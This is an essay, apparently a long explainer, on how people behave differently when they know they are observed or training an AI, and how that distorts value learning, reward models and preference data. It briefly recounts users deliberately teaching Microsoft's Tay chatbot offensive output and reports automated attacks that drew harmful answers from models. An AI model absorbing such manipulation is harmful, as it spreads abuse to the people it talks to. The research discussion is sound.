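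The 2023 and 2024 results don't establish whether people change their behavior deliberately. In the usual version of the experiment, a participant might reject a low offer out of anger or to train a more generous AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these motives by having participants train an AI responder that would later receive proposals from them or from other participants.

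Suppose a participant who expects to make those later proposals is offered $2. Accepting earns $2 now and teaches the AI to accept low offers, so the participant can later offer it $2 and keep $8. Rejecting forfeits the $2 and may teach the AI to hold out for more. Someone who wants the money and thinks it through should accept. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

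A person could also reject the $2 deliberately, believing that no one should accept such a split, so the experiments are stronger evidence against careful moneymaking than against deliberation in general. Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that participants may not be thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

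The distinction affects what a developer could do about the shift. Machine learning theory about people who manipulate an algorithm's training data generally assumes that they respond in whatever way serves them best. If people respond from intuition instead, a correction built on that assumption would be wrong, and asking them to act naturally might not help much either.

### Agreeing, knowing and reading

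In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would train an AI and made sure those people knew it. A company that asks for consent usually shows a notice and a button, and people may not read the notice. Asking could change the data if some people refuse, if those who agree behave differently because they know about the training, or if those who read the details behave differently because of what they read.

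In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tried to separate these. They kept the ultimatum game and again told only some participants about the training. In the first of two experiments, they varied whether people could opt into the training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it knew in general terms that training would take place, but they behaved much like people who knew nothing of any training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

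In the earlier experiments, simply telling people about the training was enough to change their behavior, but the screen repeated the information in every round, so they could hardly miss it. Participants in *Opting In?* could click past it, as most people do with a real notice. This probably explains the different results, since people who agree to a sentence in a second and then forget it are unlikely to act on it ten minutes later.

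People chose for themselves whether to read the information, which weakens the comparison between readers and non-readers. Those who chose to find out how an AI would treat future players may already have cared more about fairness, so they might have rejected more unfair offers even without the information.

Some arithmetic shows how hard it is to tell. Let *r* be the share of opted-in participants who read, and let *R* and *N* be the rates at which readers and non-readers reject unfair offers. Suppose that reading changes nobody and merely reveals who was stricter to begin with, and ignore the few people who opted out. If chance decides who hears about the training, the uninformed group contains the same mixture of strict and lenient people, so its rejection rate *U* should be

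*U* = *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*

and the non-readers should fall below the uninformed group by

*U* − *N* = *r*(*R* − *N*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% read, that readers reject 70% of unfair offers, and that non-readers reject 55%. If reading has no effect, the uninformed group should reject 58%, three points more than the non-readers. Treiman and colleagues found that non-readers and uninformed people behaved similarly, which is some evidence that reading has an effect. But an experiment with about 100 people in each group could easily miss a three-point gap.

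Comparing everyone who had the chance to read the information with everyone who didn't would avoid the problem of self-selection, but it would also dilute the effect. If reading caused the whole 15-point gap in the example, the average for the group with access would rise by only three points. A better design would choose some people at random and make sure they read it.

The 2023 experiments come close to randomly assigning who reads the information, since they randomly chose who received it and made it hard to avoid. The informed groups rejected more unfair offers, so reading probably causes at least part of the gap that *Opting In?* reported. The rest may well come from differences between people who read and people who don't.

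In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues found that brief and detailed disclosures led to similar reading times and changes in behaviour. If people had read the detailed notices for longer and rejected more, that would have been good evidence that reading caused the change. The similar results could mean that people who engage at all take in the main point from a short text, or that the same fair-minded people open the notice whatever its length. In either case, a regulator who requires more detail should not expect it to change the data much.

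If nearly everyone opted in, there can't have been much selection bias, because the bias depends on the share who refuse. But the experiment used a harmless game in which an AI learned about splitting $10. People are likely to refuse more often, and for more varied reasons, when a company asks for their private messages, so refusal may matter more in that case.

People who opt in without reading the notice give weak consent at best, yet this is probably the most common kind. *Opting In?* suggests that they behave much like people who were never asked. If so, a dataset gathered through an ordinary consent notice would differ from one gathered without asking mainly because some people refuse and a minority read the notice.

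### Teaching in a crowd

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), by a separate group of economists, reports a more limited effect in a different game. Participants first earned points by searching through grids of zeros and ones. The researchers then paired them up, and one member of each pair (the dictator) made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points, while the other had no say. An algorithm learned from those choices and made a 31st choice for real money.

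In this study, an actual model learned from people's behaviour, but it was a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) predicting one person's next choice, which is very different from a language model. It was built to imitate the dictator as accurately as possible, so if the dictator became less selfish, its predictions would probably become less selfish too.

Every participant knew that an algorithm was learning from the dictator's choices. Some were also told that the choices would help train an algorithm to decide for a future pair of strangers. This did not change what dictators chose, and neither did linking their own later earnings to those of the future pair. Dictators became less selfish only when there was also an even chance that they would swap places with the receiver in those later earnings, so that a selfish algorithm might reduce what they earned.

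Treiman, Ho and Kool's participants, by contrast, gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would encounter. The two findings are compatible because Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about training with people who did not, while Klockmann and colleagues told everyone about it and varied only who would face the consequences. The games also differ. Rejecting a low offer punishes someone who has treated you badly, which may be satisfying, while sharing in a dictator game only costs money. Knowing about training may make people stricter with others without making them more generous.

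In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) also varied how many people trained the algorithm. Some dictators were its only source of data, some shared the training with one other person, and some shared it with 99 others. Both groups that shared the training chose more selfishly than those who trained the algorithm alone.

Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing the training weakens people's sense of responsibility. Dictators who are one of 100 could also be more selfish because each has little influence on the payment that the algorithm later decides. To test this, the researchers included dictators who trained an algorithm alone but whose own pay did not depend on it. These dictators were no more selfish than those training an algorithm that would decide their own pay.

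This limits how far the ultimatum experiments apply to large models. Someone whose forum post is added to trillions of tokens has far less influence than one dictator in 100, and may see no point in setting a good example. But everyone in the study knew about the training, so we can't tell from it whether people who feel their contribution is negligible behave more or less selfishly than people who don't know about the training. The study does suggest that a small, personal system, such as an assistant that learns from one household, could prompt more deliberate good behaviour than a web-scale model.

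### Being watched by a person

Wanting to impress a human observer and wanting to teach a machine are different motives, but real data collection often invites both. A company may use a recorded customer call to train a model, and a supervisor may also listen to it. Treiman, Ho and Kool cite earlier work in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine than to a person. If people care less about how they appear to a machine, the notice "a member of our team may review this conversation" could change behaviour more than one that mentions only training.

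Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested how people behave when they expect someone to look at how they work. In the experiment, 220 Americans on Prolific sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, clock or truck. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. Correct answers could earn a $5 bonus, and using the AI carried no penalty.

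All participants had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half of them also knew that the researcher on the call would review how often they had followed the AI and compare them with the average. This group switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, a reduction of about a tenth, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

The people in this experiment were doing the kind of task that often produces labels for an AI, though they were not training one. The prospect of being judged made their answers worse. They seem to have worried that relying on the AI would look lazy, and avoided it even though this lowered their chance of a bonus. Being observed pushes people towards what they think the observer approves of, which may not be honesty or accuracy. The true effect may be larger, because people who disliked the idea of a video call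 could decline to join the study. Almog also found that participants from ethnic minorities reacted more strongly, so observation may distort some groups' data more than others'.

Hospitals provide a comparison closer to covert recording, because the same behaviour can be measured with or without an observer nearby. Many hospitals send auditors to count how often staff clean their hands. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) used electronic records from soap and sanitiser dispensers to compare their use with and without an auditor present. In the hallways, staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight, and the increase began after the auditor arrived.

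A threefold difference is very large, but hand washing is unusually likely to show a large effect, because everybody in a hospital knows what the auditor wants to see and can do it in a few seconds. There is no equally clear right way to argue with a spouse or console a friend. People who know they are being recorded in such conversations may become politer, duller or more theatrical, and these changes may partly cancel out in the average.

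Researchers often call changes in behavior caused by being observed the Hawthorne effect, after studies of workers at an American telephone-equipment factory in the 1920s and 1930s. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all from the health sciences. Most found some effect, but the methods and results varied so much that the reviewers could say little about its usual size or when it occurs. AI developers therefore have no standard figure for correcting a dataset. The reviewers argued for replacing the single label with more precise concepts.

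People may also get used to being recorded. Psychologists who study everyday talk sometimes ask volunteers to carry an electronically activated recorder, a small device that captures snippets of sound through the day. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Obtrusiveness of and Participants' Compliance with the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, Mehl and Holleran (2007) found that wearers were conscious of it for about the first two hours and then largely stopped noticing it. This held for 96 people over two days and for a much smaller group over a week and a half.

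If people get used to smart glasses or a home assistant in the same way, most of the data a willing household donates would come from people who have forgotten the microphone. But Mehl and Holleran studied how much the device intruded, and had no secret recordings of the same people for comparison. People can stop thinking about a recorder and still avoid certain subjects near it. The 2024 experiments suggest that people might also stop thinking about the training but keep the behaviour they adopted because of it. Repeated reminders, such as a notice every morning or a webcam icon in every round, would interrupt habituation.

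### Teaching an AI to behave badly

In most of the experiments above, people who knew they were teaching an AI either became fairer or did not change. By contrast, when Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations with users, they deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023).

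Tay is one of the few cases in which the effect is visible in the system as well as in the people, since it posted offensive tweets of its own. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody knows what the same users would have written if they had thought Tay was a person, or how many ordinary conversations it had alongside the hostile ones. Still, the case shows that people who know they are training an AI do not always set it a good example.

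The circumstances may explain much of the difference. The ultimatum game's players were paid, took part one at a time and had only two possible responses, one of which was a natural way to object to unfairness. Tay's users had an open text box, an audience and a chance to embarrass a large company. People who resent an AI company may have stronger reasons than most to mislead its models if they find out that the models are learning from them. Treiman told Washington University in St. Louis that the motivation to train for fairness was encouraging, but that "other people might have different agendas".

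People with good intentions can also change their behaviour in different ways when they train an AI. In the ultimatum game, nearly everyone agrees that an equal split is fair. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with the allocation of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give to age, urgency and time on the waiting list. If doctors knew that an AI was learning from their decisions, some might favour the young more than they normally would and others might favour the sickest. The average could stay the same while individual decisions became more extreme.

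### A dataset with both kinds of people in it

A developer who collects behavioural data from a product with a consent notice will get it from both informed and uninformed users. In the invented example above, 20% of users read the notice and reject 70% of unfair offers, while the rest reject 55%. A model trained to predict the choices of a typical user would learn a rejection rate of 58%, which matches neither group's rate.

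The mixture can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's values. Suppose the company redesigns the notice so that nobody can miss it, and suppose that reading really does cause the whole difference. The rejection rate in the new data would rise from 58% to 70%. Someone comparing the two versions of the dataset might conclude that the public had become less tolerant of unfairness, and a model retrained on the new version would become stricter in the same way. (Which of the two rates is the better guide to what people want is a separate problem.)

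If the dataset recorded who had read the notice, the developer could analyse readers and non-readers separately or adjust their weights. Usually it records only the choice or the message. Treiman, Ho and Kool call for developers to document these shifts in behaviour and take them into account. Logging whether a user opened the notice, and for how long, would be an easy first step. But it would miss people who learned about the training from a news report or kept a habit from an earlier product, and it would require collecting more information about users.

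A record of consent does not reliably show whether people knew they were being observed. Many people who agree have not read what they agreed to, and *Opting In?* suggests that they act much as if nobody had told them. Conversely, some bystanders in covert recordings may recognise the recording light on a pair of smart glasses and watch what they say, although nobody has asked for their consent.

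## Whether unobserved behaviour is a truer guide to human values

In the ultimatum game, people who knew they were training an AI rejected more low offers than people who did not. A developer with both sets of choices has to decide which the AI should learn from, and there are serious arguments for each.

One position is that people show what they value when they think nobody is watching. Anyone can praise patience in a survey, and a couple who know they are being recorded can be patient for an evening. A couple who don't know have no reason to pretend, so a hidden recording should give a more accurate picture of their values, even though it was wrong to make.

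The other position is that people who mean to teach choose what to pass on. A father who swears at other drivers when he is alone may stop when his daughter is in the car. He isn't lying to her about his values, because he would rather she didn't pick up the swearing and may wish he swore less himself. If an AI is going to deal with millions of people, perhaps it should learn from how he behaves when she is there.

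*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of preference. Stated preferences are those a person reports, revealed preferences are those that best explain what the person does, and deep preferences are those that would best satisfy the person's deeper values and commitments. The father's swearing is evidence of a revealed preference, and his wish to stop is probably closer to a deep one. Supporters of each position claim that theirs is the better way to identify deep preferences, which Clatterbuck and colleagues consider the hardest kind to elicit.

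### Evidence from choices and from words

Observed choices have advantages over self-report. Clatterbuck and colleagues note common problems with asking people, who forget, see themselves too favourably, and try to make a good impression. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an online experiment in which one AI saw participants' past choices and another got their preferences in writing. The AI that saw past choices predicted participants' choices better, and needed only two past choices to match the other. This was mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words, which is a different problem from dishonesty. The test also favours choices, since success meant predicting more choices.

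What people say about themselves is sometimes a good guide too. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey of 22,000 Germans in which simply asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of that willingness. The answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

Choices can also mislead when nobody is pretending. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Julia Li (2026) points out that circumstances constrain what people do and people may adapt their preferences to what they can get. A man who buys the cheapest bread every week may simply be short of money. Li also cites two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

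According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), AI researchers largely adopted revealed preference theory without considering alternatives when they began to train models on human comparisons. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead assumes that people in a new situation often have no ready-made preference and form one by reflecting. If so, a hidden recording of someone facing an unfamiliar choice might capture a first reaction rather than a settled value.

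### Inferring wants from noisy choices

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the problem precise. It uses observations of a person's actions to infer what that person must find rewarding, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and learns how to act.

It needs an assumption about how wants produce actions. People make mistakes, so researchers often assume that better options are more likely but never certain:

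P(action | wants) = exp(value of the action / λ) / Σ exp(value of each available action / λ)

The sum covers every action the person could have taken. If λ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best option, and if λ is very large, the choice is close to random. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, which favours the wants that would have made the observed actions likely:

P(wants | actions) ∝ P(actions | wants) × P(wants)

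Reward models typically use a version of the same formula, in which the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A responder in the ultimatum game gets an offer of $2 out of $10. The proposer would keep $8, so the gap between them would be $6. Let *w* be the weight the responder puts on each dollar of that gap. Accepting is then worth 2 − 6*w*, and rejecting is worth nothing. With λ set to 1, the formula becomes

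P(reject) = σ(*w* × 6 − 2), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Suppose people who are unaware of any training reject this offer 50% of the time. Since σ(0) is 0.5, 6*w* must equal 2, so *w* is 0.33. Now suppose people who know they are training an AI reject it 60% of the time. Since σ(0.405) is 0.6, 6*w* must equal 2.405, so *w* is 0.40.

If the people who heard about the training were chosen at random, the two groups should care about fairness equally. A learner that doesn't account for awareness would still estimate that the second group cares roughly 20% more. The error also affects its predictions for other offers. With *w* at 0.40, the learner would predict that people reject a $1 offer 90% of the time, but the uninformed people in the example would reject it 84% of the time.

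A learner that knows the recording conditions can add a term *t* for the effort to teach:

P(reject | told about training) = σ(*w* × 6 − 2 + *t*)

It estimates *w* from the uninformed group, gets 0.33 again, and finds that *t* is 0.405. Wanting to teach the AI affected these people as much as making the offer about 41 cents worse.

Without a record of who knew, the learner can't separate *w* from *t*. Any pair of values for which 6*w* + *t* equals 2.405 fits the informed group's choices equally well, including a *w* of 0.25 with a large teaching effort. Data on other offers would help if people taught equally hard at every offer. But if they teach harder when the offer is worse, the effort grows with the gap and can't be distinguished from a stronger taste for fairness.

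The correction works only with choices from people who didn't know about the training but otherwise resemble those who did. The term *t* also includes any other effect of the announcement, such as a wish to look good. But researchers can get the uninformed choices without secret recording. In the ultimatum-game study, they came from volunteers who had agreed to take part.

A language model in pretraining does nothing so elaborate, and would simply reproduce whichever rejection rate was in its data.

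### Doing a task and showing it

Teaching can make people's wants easier to infer, although the example treats it as a distortion to remove. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely if someone draws even numbers at random from a finite list. A teacher would pick the second, because a pupil who saw the first might think the lesson was about the number 2.

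Their model of a teacher builds on the inverse learner above. Someone who is simply doing a task picks good actions. Someone who is showing it picks actions that would lead an observer to the right conclusion:

P(path | wants, showing) ∝ P(observer infers those wants | path)^α

A larger α means a more determined teacher.

Ho and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online. In the first experiment, 59 participants moved across a grid towards one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while others earned one based on how well a partner who saw their moves could find it. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, participants whose bonus depended on a partner took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

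In the second experiment, participants crossed coloured tiles, knowing which colours were safe and which cost points. Those who were showing the task rather than just doing it wandered across several safe colours and averaged 1.38 returns to squares they had already visited, against 0.10 for the others. Both groups won about the same number of points. A standard inverse learning algorithm recovered the tiles' true values better from the paths of those who were showing, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing the task.

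This supports the second position up to a point, because behaviour aimed at a learner can be more informative than behaviour that ignores one. But the participants had been told by the researchers which tiles were safe, so they could not teach nobler values than their own, whereas the father in the car can. The experiment shows that teaching can convey a given value efficiently, but it does not show whether people teach the values they live by.

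### When the person and the machine want the same thing

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that inverse reinforcement learning alone is the wrong way to align a machine. A robot that watches someone every morning will infer that the person wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to desire coffee for itself. Making coffee efficiently while the robot watches is also a poor way to teach it, since the person would do better to point out where the spare beans are.

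"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though no rule requires them to.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

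Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is making what she likes best learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

She should therefore make one of each when the 51 she gets from a mixture is more than both the total from paperclips, 92θ, and the total from staples, 92(1 − θ). This holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

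In this case, the choice she makes to teach the robot misrepresents what she wants. A robot that takes her choice at face value wrongly infers that she is exactly indifferent between staples and paperclips. But it serves her better than it would have if she had shown her slight preference honestly. People who train an AI to reject unfair offers may similarly exaggerate their own taste for fairness to get the behaviour they want from it.

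Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach it than from demonstrations that earned the most reward. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of teaching in solutions to larger problems, and the robots in those solutions interpreted it as teaching. In both studies an algorithm played the person as well as the robot, so the results describe what ideal or nearly ideal teachers would do.

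### Mistaking a teacher for a doer

A developer often doesn't know whether the people in a dataset were teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong guess does more damage. They call a person literal if she just does the task and pedagogic if she teaches. A literal learner assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes that she is teaching. If *U* is the payoff that the two share, then

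*U*(teacher, pedagogic learner) ≥ *U*(teacher, literal learner) ≥ *U*(doer, literal learner) ≥ *U*(doer, pedagogic learner)

The proof combines three inequalities. A pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as a literal learner does. A teacher by definition does at least as well with a literal learner as a doer would. A literal learner is the best response to a doer, so it does at least as well with a doer as a pedagogic learner does. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than looking for lessons in the behaviour of someone who wasn't teaching.

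Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected from people. The literal learner did much better with teachers than the pedagogic learner did with doers, as the proof implies. More surprisingly, it also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

One reason is that people who mean to teach don't do it consistently. The literal model fit 89.7% of the doers better, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap. Giving the pedagogic learner a more realistic model of people made no difference, and Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour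 better can still lead to worse conclusions about what people want.

For the ultimatum example, this is a reason to estimate *w* from people who didn't know about the training, as the correction did, rather than from a theory of how people teach. But the 2019 proof doesn't cover this example, because it assumes that teaching never leaves a literal learner worse off. If success means estimating people's private taste for fairness, teaching did leave the learner worse off, since its estimate was 0.40 and the true value was 0.33.

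Taking behaviour literally can lead to a conclusion that is too strong, as with the ultimatum players, or too weak. In Milli and Dragan's example, a teacher who may walk on the grass always does so, to show that it is allowed. If she stays on the pavement, the grass must be forbidden, but a learner who takes her behaviour literally only half suspects this.

Whether 0.40 is an error depends on what the AI is for. An economist who wants to predict how strangers bargain should use 0.33. A developer building an agent to bargain for people might prefer 0.40 if those people want it to behave that way. Correcting for awareness would then remove what they gave up money to teach it. Knowing the recording conditions lets a developer calculate both figures, but it isn't enough to choose between them.

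### Private, anonymous and public records

Real records of unguarded behaviour are messier than the game or the grid. They include conversations recorded without some speakers' knowledge, as in parts of the London-Lund Corpus of British English, and office email whose writers did not expect it to become public, such as that of the energy company Enron. Anonymous forums and AI chat logs that users donate are partly private in other ways.

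| Record | Audience the person had in mind | Other differences from ordinary public text |
|---|---|---|
| Covertly recorded speech | Whoever was in the room | Spoken, unplanned, from a few settings |
| Leaked office email | Colleagues and managers | One employer, mostly about work |
| Anonymous forum | Strangers who can't identify the writer | Subculture with its own jokes and norms |
| Donated chatbot logs | A machine, and perhaps its developer | Mostly requests, from willing donors |

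Everyone in these records had an audience. An Enron trader writing to his boss had more reason to choose his words carefully than many people posting online. If a model trained on Enron email was more deferential than one trained on newspaper comments, office hierarchy would explain the difference at least as well as privacy. A better comparison would use the same people in the same setting and vary only whether they knew they were being recorded. Conversations in which only some speakers know about the recorder come close, although those speakers may steer the conversation.

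Anonymity removes some of the consequences of speaking, but it may also give people a reason to shock others. 4chan, a forum where most people post without a username, contains a lot of abuse. Its users may be saying what they privately think or what gets a reaction, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

Researchers have at least measured an effect of forum text on trained models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text. They trained two models at each 4chan share from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two standard collections, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

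Before any further training, models trained on more 4chan data generally produced more toxic output. This pattern reversed after the researchers tried to make the models civil. The table gives scores on Toxigen, one of the two prompt collections, whose prompts concern 13 demographic groups.

| What the researchers did after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
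| Added an instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Trained on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Steered weakly | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Steered strongly | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Strong steering made both models considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one whose training data included 4chan, while weak steering did little such damage. Strong steering also reduced the success rate of automated attacks designed to draw out harmful answers, from at least 80% on both models to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the other.

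Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how a model stores concepts. If a model has seen few examples of something, its representation of that thing may overlap with representations of unrelated things, so suppressing one disturbs the others. They built a tiny model to test this, and the overlap shrank as they added examples of the rare pattern. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's internal activity slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

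The benefit under steering peaked at 10% and then declined. Li and colleagues expect the best share to vary with the model and the data. They did not test a version with the same amount of extra harmless forum chat, so part of the effect could come from informal conversation rather than abuse. The scores also cover only one part of a model's values, since a model can be polite and still give selfish advice.

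Even so, the experiment suggests that unguarded data can teach a model what to recognise and avoid, whereas both positions are about whose behaviour a model should copy. Li and colleagues used 4chan posts for this purpose, so it didn't matter whether the posts were sincere. They also didn't need secret recordings, because the posts were already public. Recordings of cruelty at home might help a model recognise kinds of abuse that people rarely commit in public, but this is a guess.

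### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media feeds provide a large-scale test of learning from what people do. A typical ranking algorithm predicts which posts a user will react to and shows more of them, on the assumption that people want what they react to. Some of the signals are nearly private, since other users can't see them. In 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm counted whether a user stayed on a tweet for at least two minutes.

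*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest from accounts that user followed. Users then rated every tweet without being told which list it came from.

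The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the plain chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so the difference between how people spent their time and what they said they wanted was clearest for political tweets.

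Users' answers were not necessarily a better guide to their values than their behaviour. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger fell, but hostility towards the user's political opponents stayed about the same. The new ranking mostly removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side, which suggests that people's considered wishes were fairly one-sided. Some users may also have told the researchers what sounded respectable, which is the problem that advocates of covert data worry about.

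A later study suggests that the gap depends on the kind of reaction. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence. They then correlated the answers with the values expressed in posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow matched their stated values moderately well (0.30), while posts the algorithm promoted ran slightly against them (−0.15).

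Likes and reposts correlated with users' stated values at between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly did, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, presumably because people often reply to argue. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who keeps arguing with posts she hates may get more of them. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has tested this mechanism causally. Their engagement data cover only 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those reactions were replies.

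Reposts and replies are both public, yet they relate very differently to people's stated values, so visibility alone can't explain why some behaviour departs from what people say they value. An angry reply and an approving repost have different purposes, and a learner that treats both as signs that the person wants more of the same will misread the reply even with perfect data.

### What a secret recording can and cannot supply

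Covert data can supply some facts that other sources distort. They could show how often couples quarrel about money, how the quarrels end, and which subjects people drop when they know they are being recorded. They could also provide a baseline in situations where being in a study changes behaviour. This information is valuable to a developer who wants to predict private conduct or measure how far donated conversations depart from it.

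When people don't know they are being recorded, they don't adjust their behaviour for the recorder, but they still adjust it for the people they are with, whose opinions they care about most. A couple secretly recorded in their kitchen are performing for each other, and one may be hiding a debt from the other. A teenager who makes cruel jokes in a group chat may do it because the group expects them.

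Using unobserved behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. The noisy-choice formula treats departures from what people want as random mistakes that average out over many observations, but departures caused by habit and temptation don't average out. Someone who opens his phone at one in the morning and reads political quarrels for an hour may do the same night after night. An inverse learner counts each repetition as more evidence that he values the quarrels, so additional data make it more confident in a conclusion that may be wrong.

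The formula also requires knowing which options a person turned down. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that observers can miss alternatives someone considered, or assume the person rejected alternatives they never noticed. A recording of a woman agreeing to care for her father won't show whether she could have afforded a nurse.

Knowing what people think of their behaviour afterwards helps to tell a temptation from a value. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far people still support what happened when they look back on it with the preferences they have since formed. The answer depends on when someone asks. The father might defend his swearing while he is still at the traffic lights and regret it by dinner. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest combining observed choices with direct questions, such as how satisfied a user was with a particular trade. A developer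 who records people openly can ask them which moments they would want an AI to learn from, but one who records them secretly can't ask without revealing the recording.

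## What labels record when workers are coerced or under pressure

Developers already openly ask people what they want from an AI when they pay many workers to compare answers for a reward model. But a worker may be thinking about things like whether a reviewer will reject her choice or how many minutes are left on the timer, as well as which answer is better.

### From comparisons to a reward model

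Developers usually learn a reward model's scores, written *r* here, with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the formula assumes that each item has a hidden strength *p*, and that a judge picks A over B with probability *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Writing each strength as *e*^*r* turns this into

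P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ is the same function as in the ultimatum-game example. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Training adjusts the scores to reduce −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), added up over all the comparisons. If many workers compare the same two answers, the best fit is the gap in scores that reproduces the share who chose A.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers who follow their own judgement prefer A to B 60% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in A's favour. Then suppose 30% of the workers always choose B, whatever they think of it, because they believe the client wants it. The other 70% still choose A 60% of the time, so A wins 42% of the comparisons. The gap becomes −0.32, and the reward model scores B higher even though most workers think A is better.

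The next stage of training enlarges the difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual method, which rewards the main model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. The last column of the table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model originally gave only A and B, equally often.

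| Who labels | Comparisons won by A | Learned gap, *r*(A) − *r*(B) | How often the trained model answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses their own judgement | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 30% guess at random | 57% | 0.28 | 94% |
| 30% always give the client's supposed answer, B | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |

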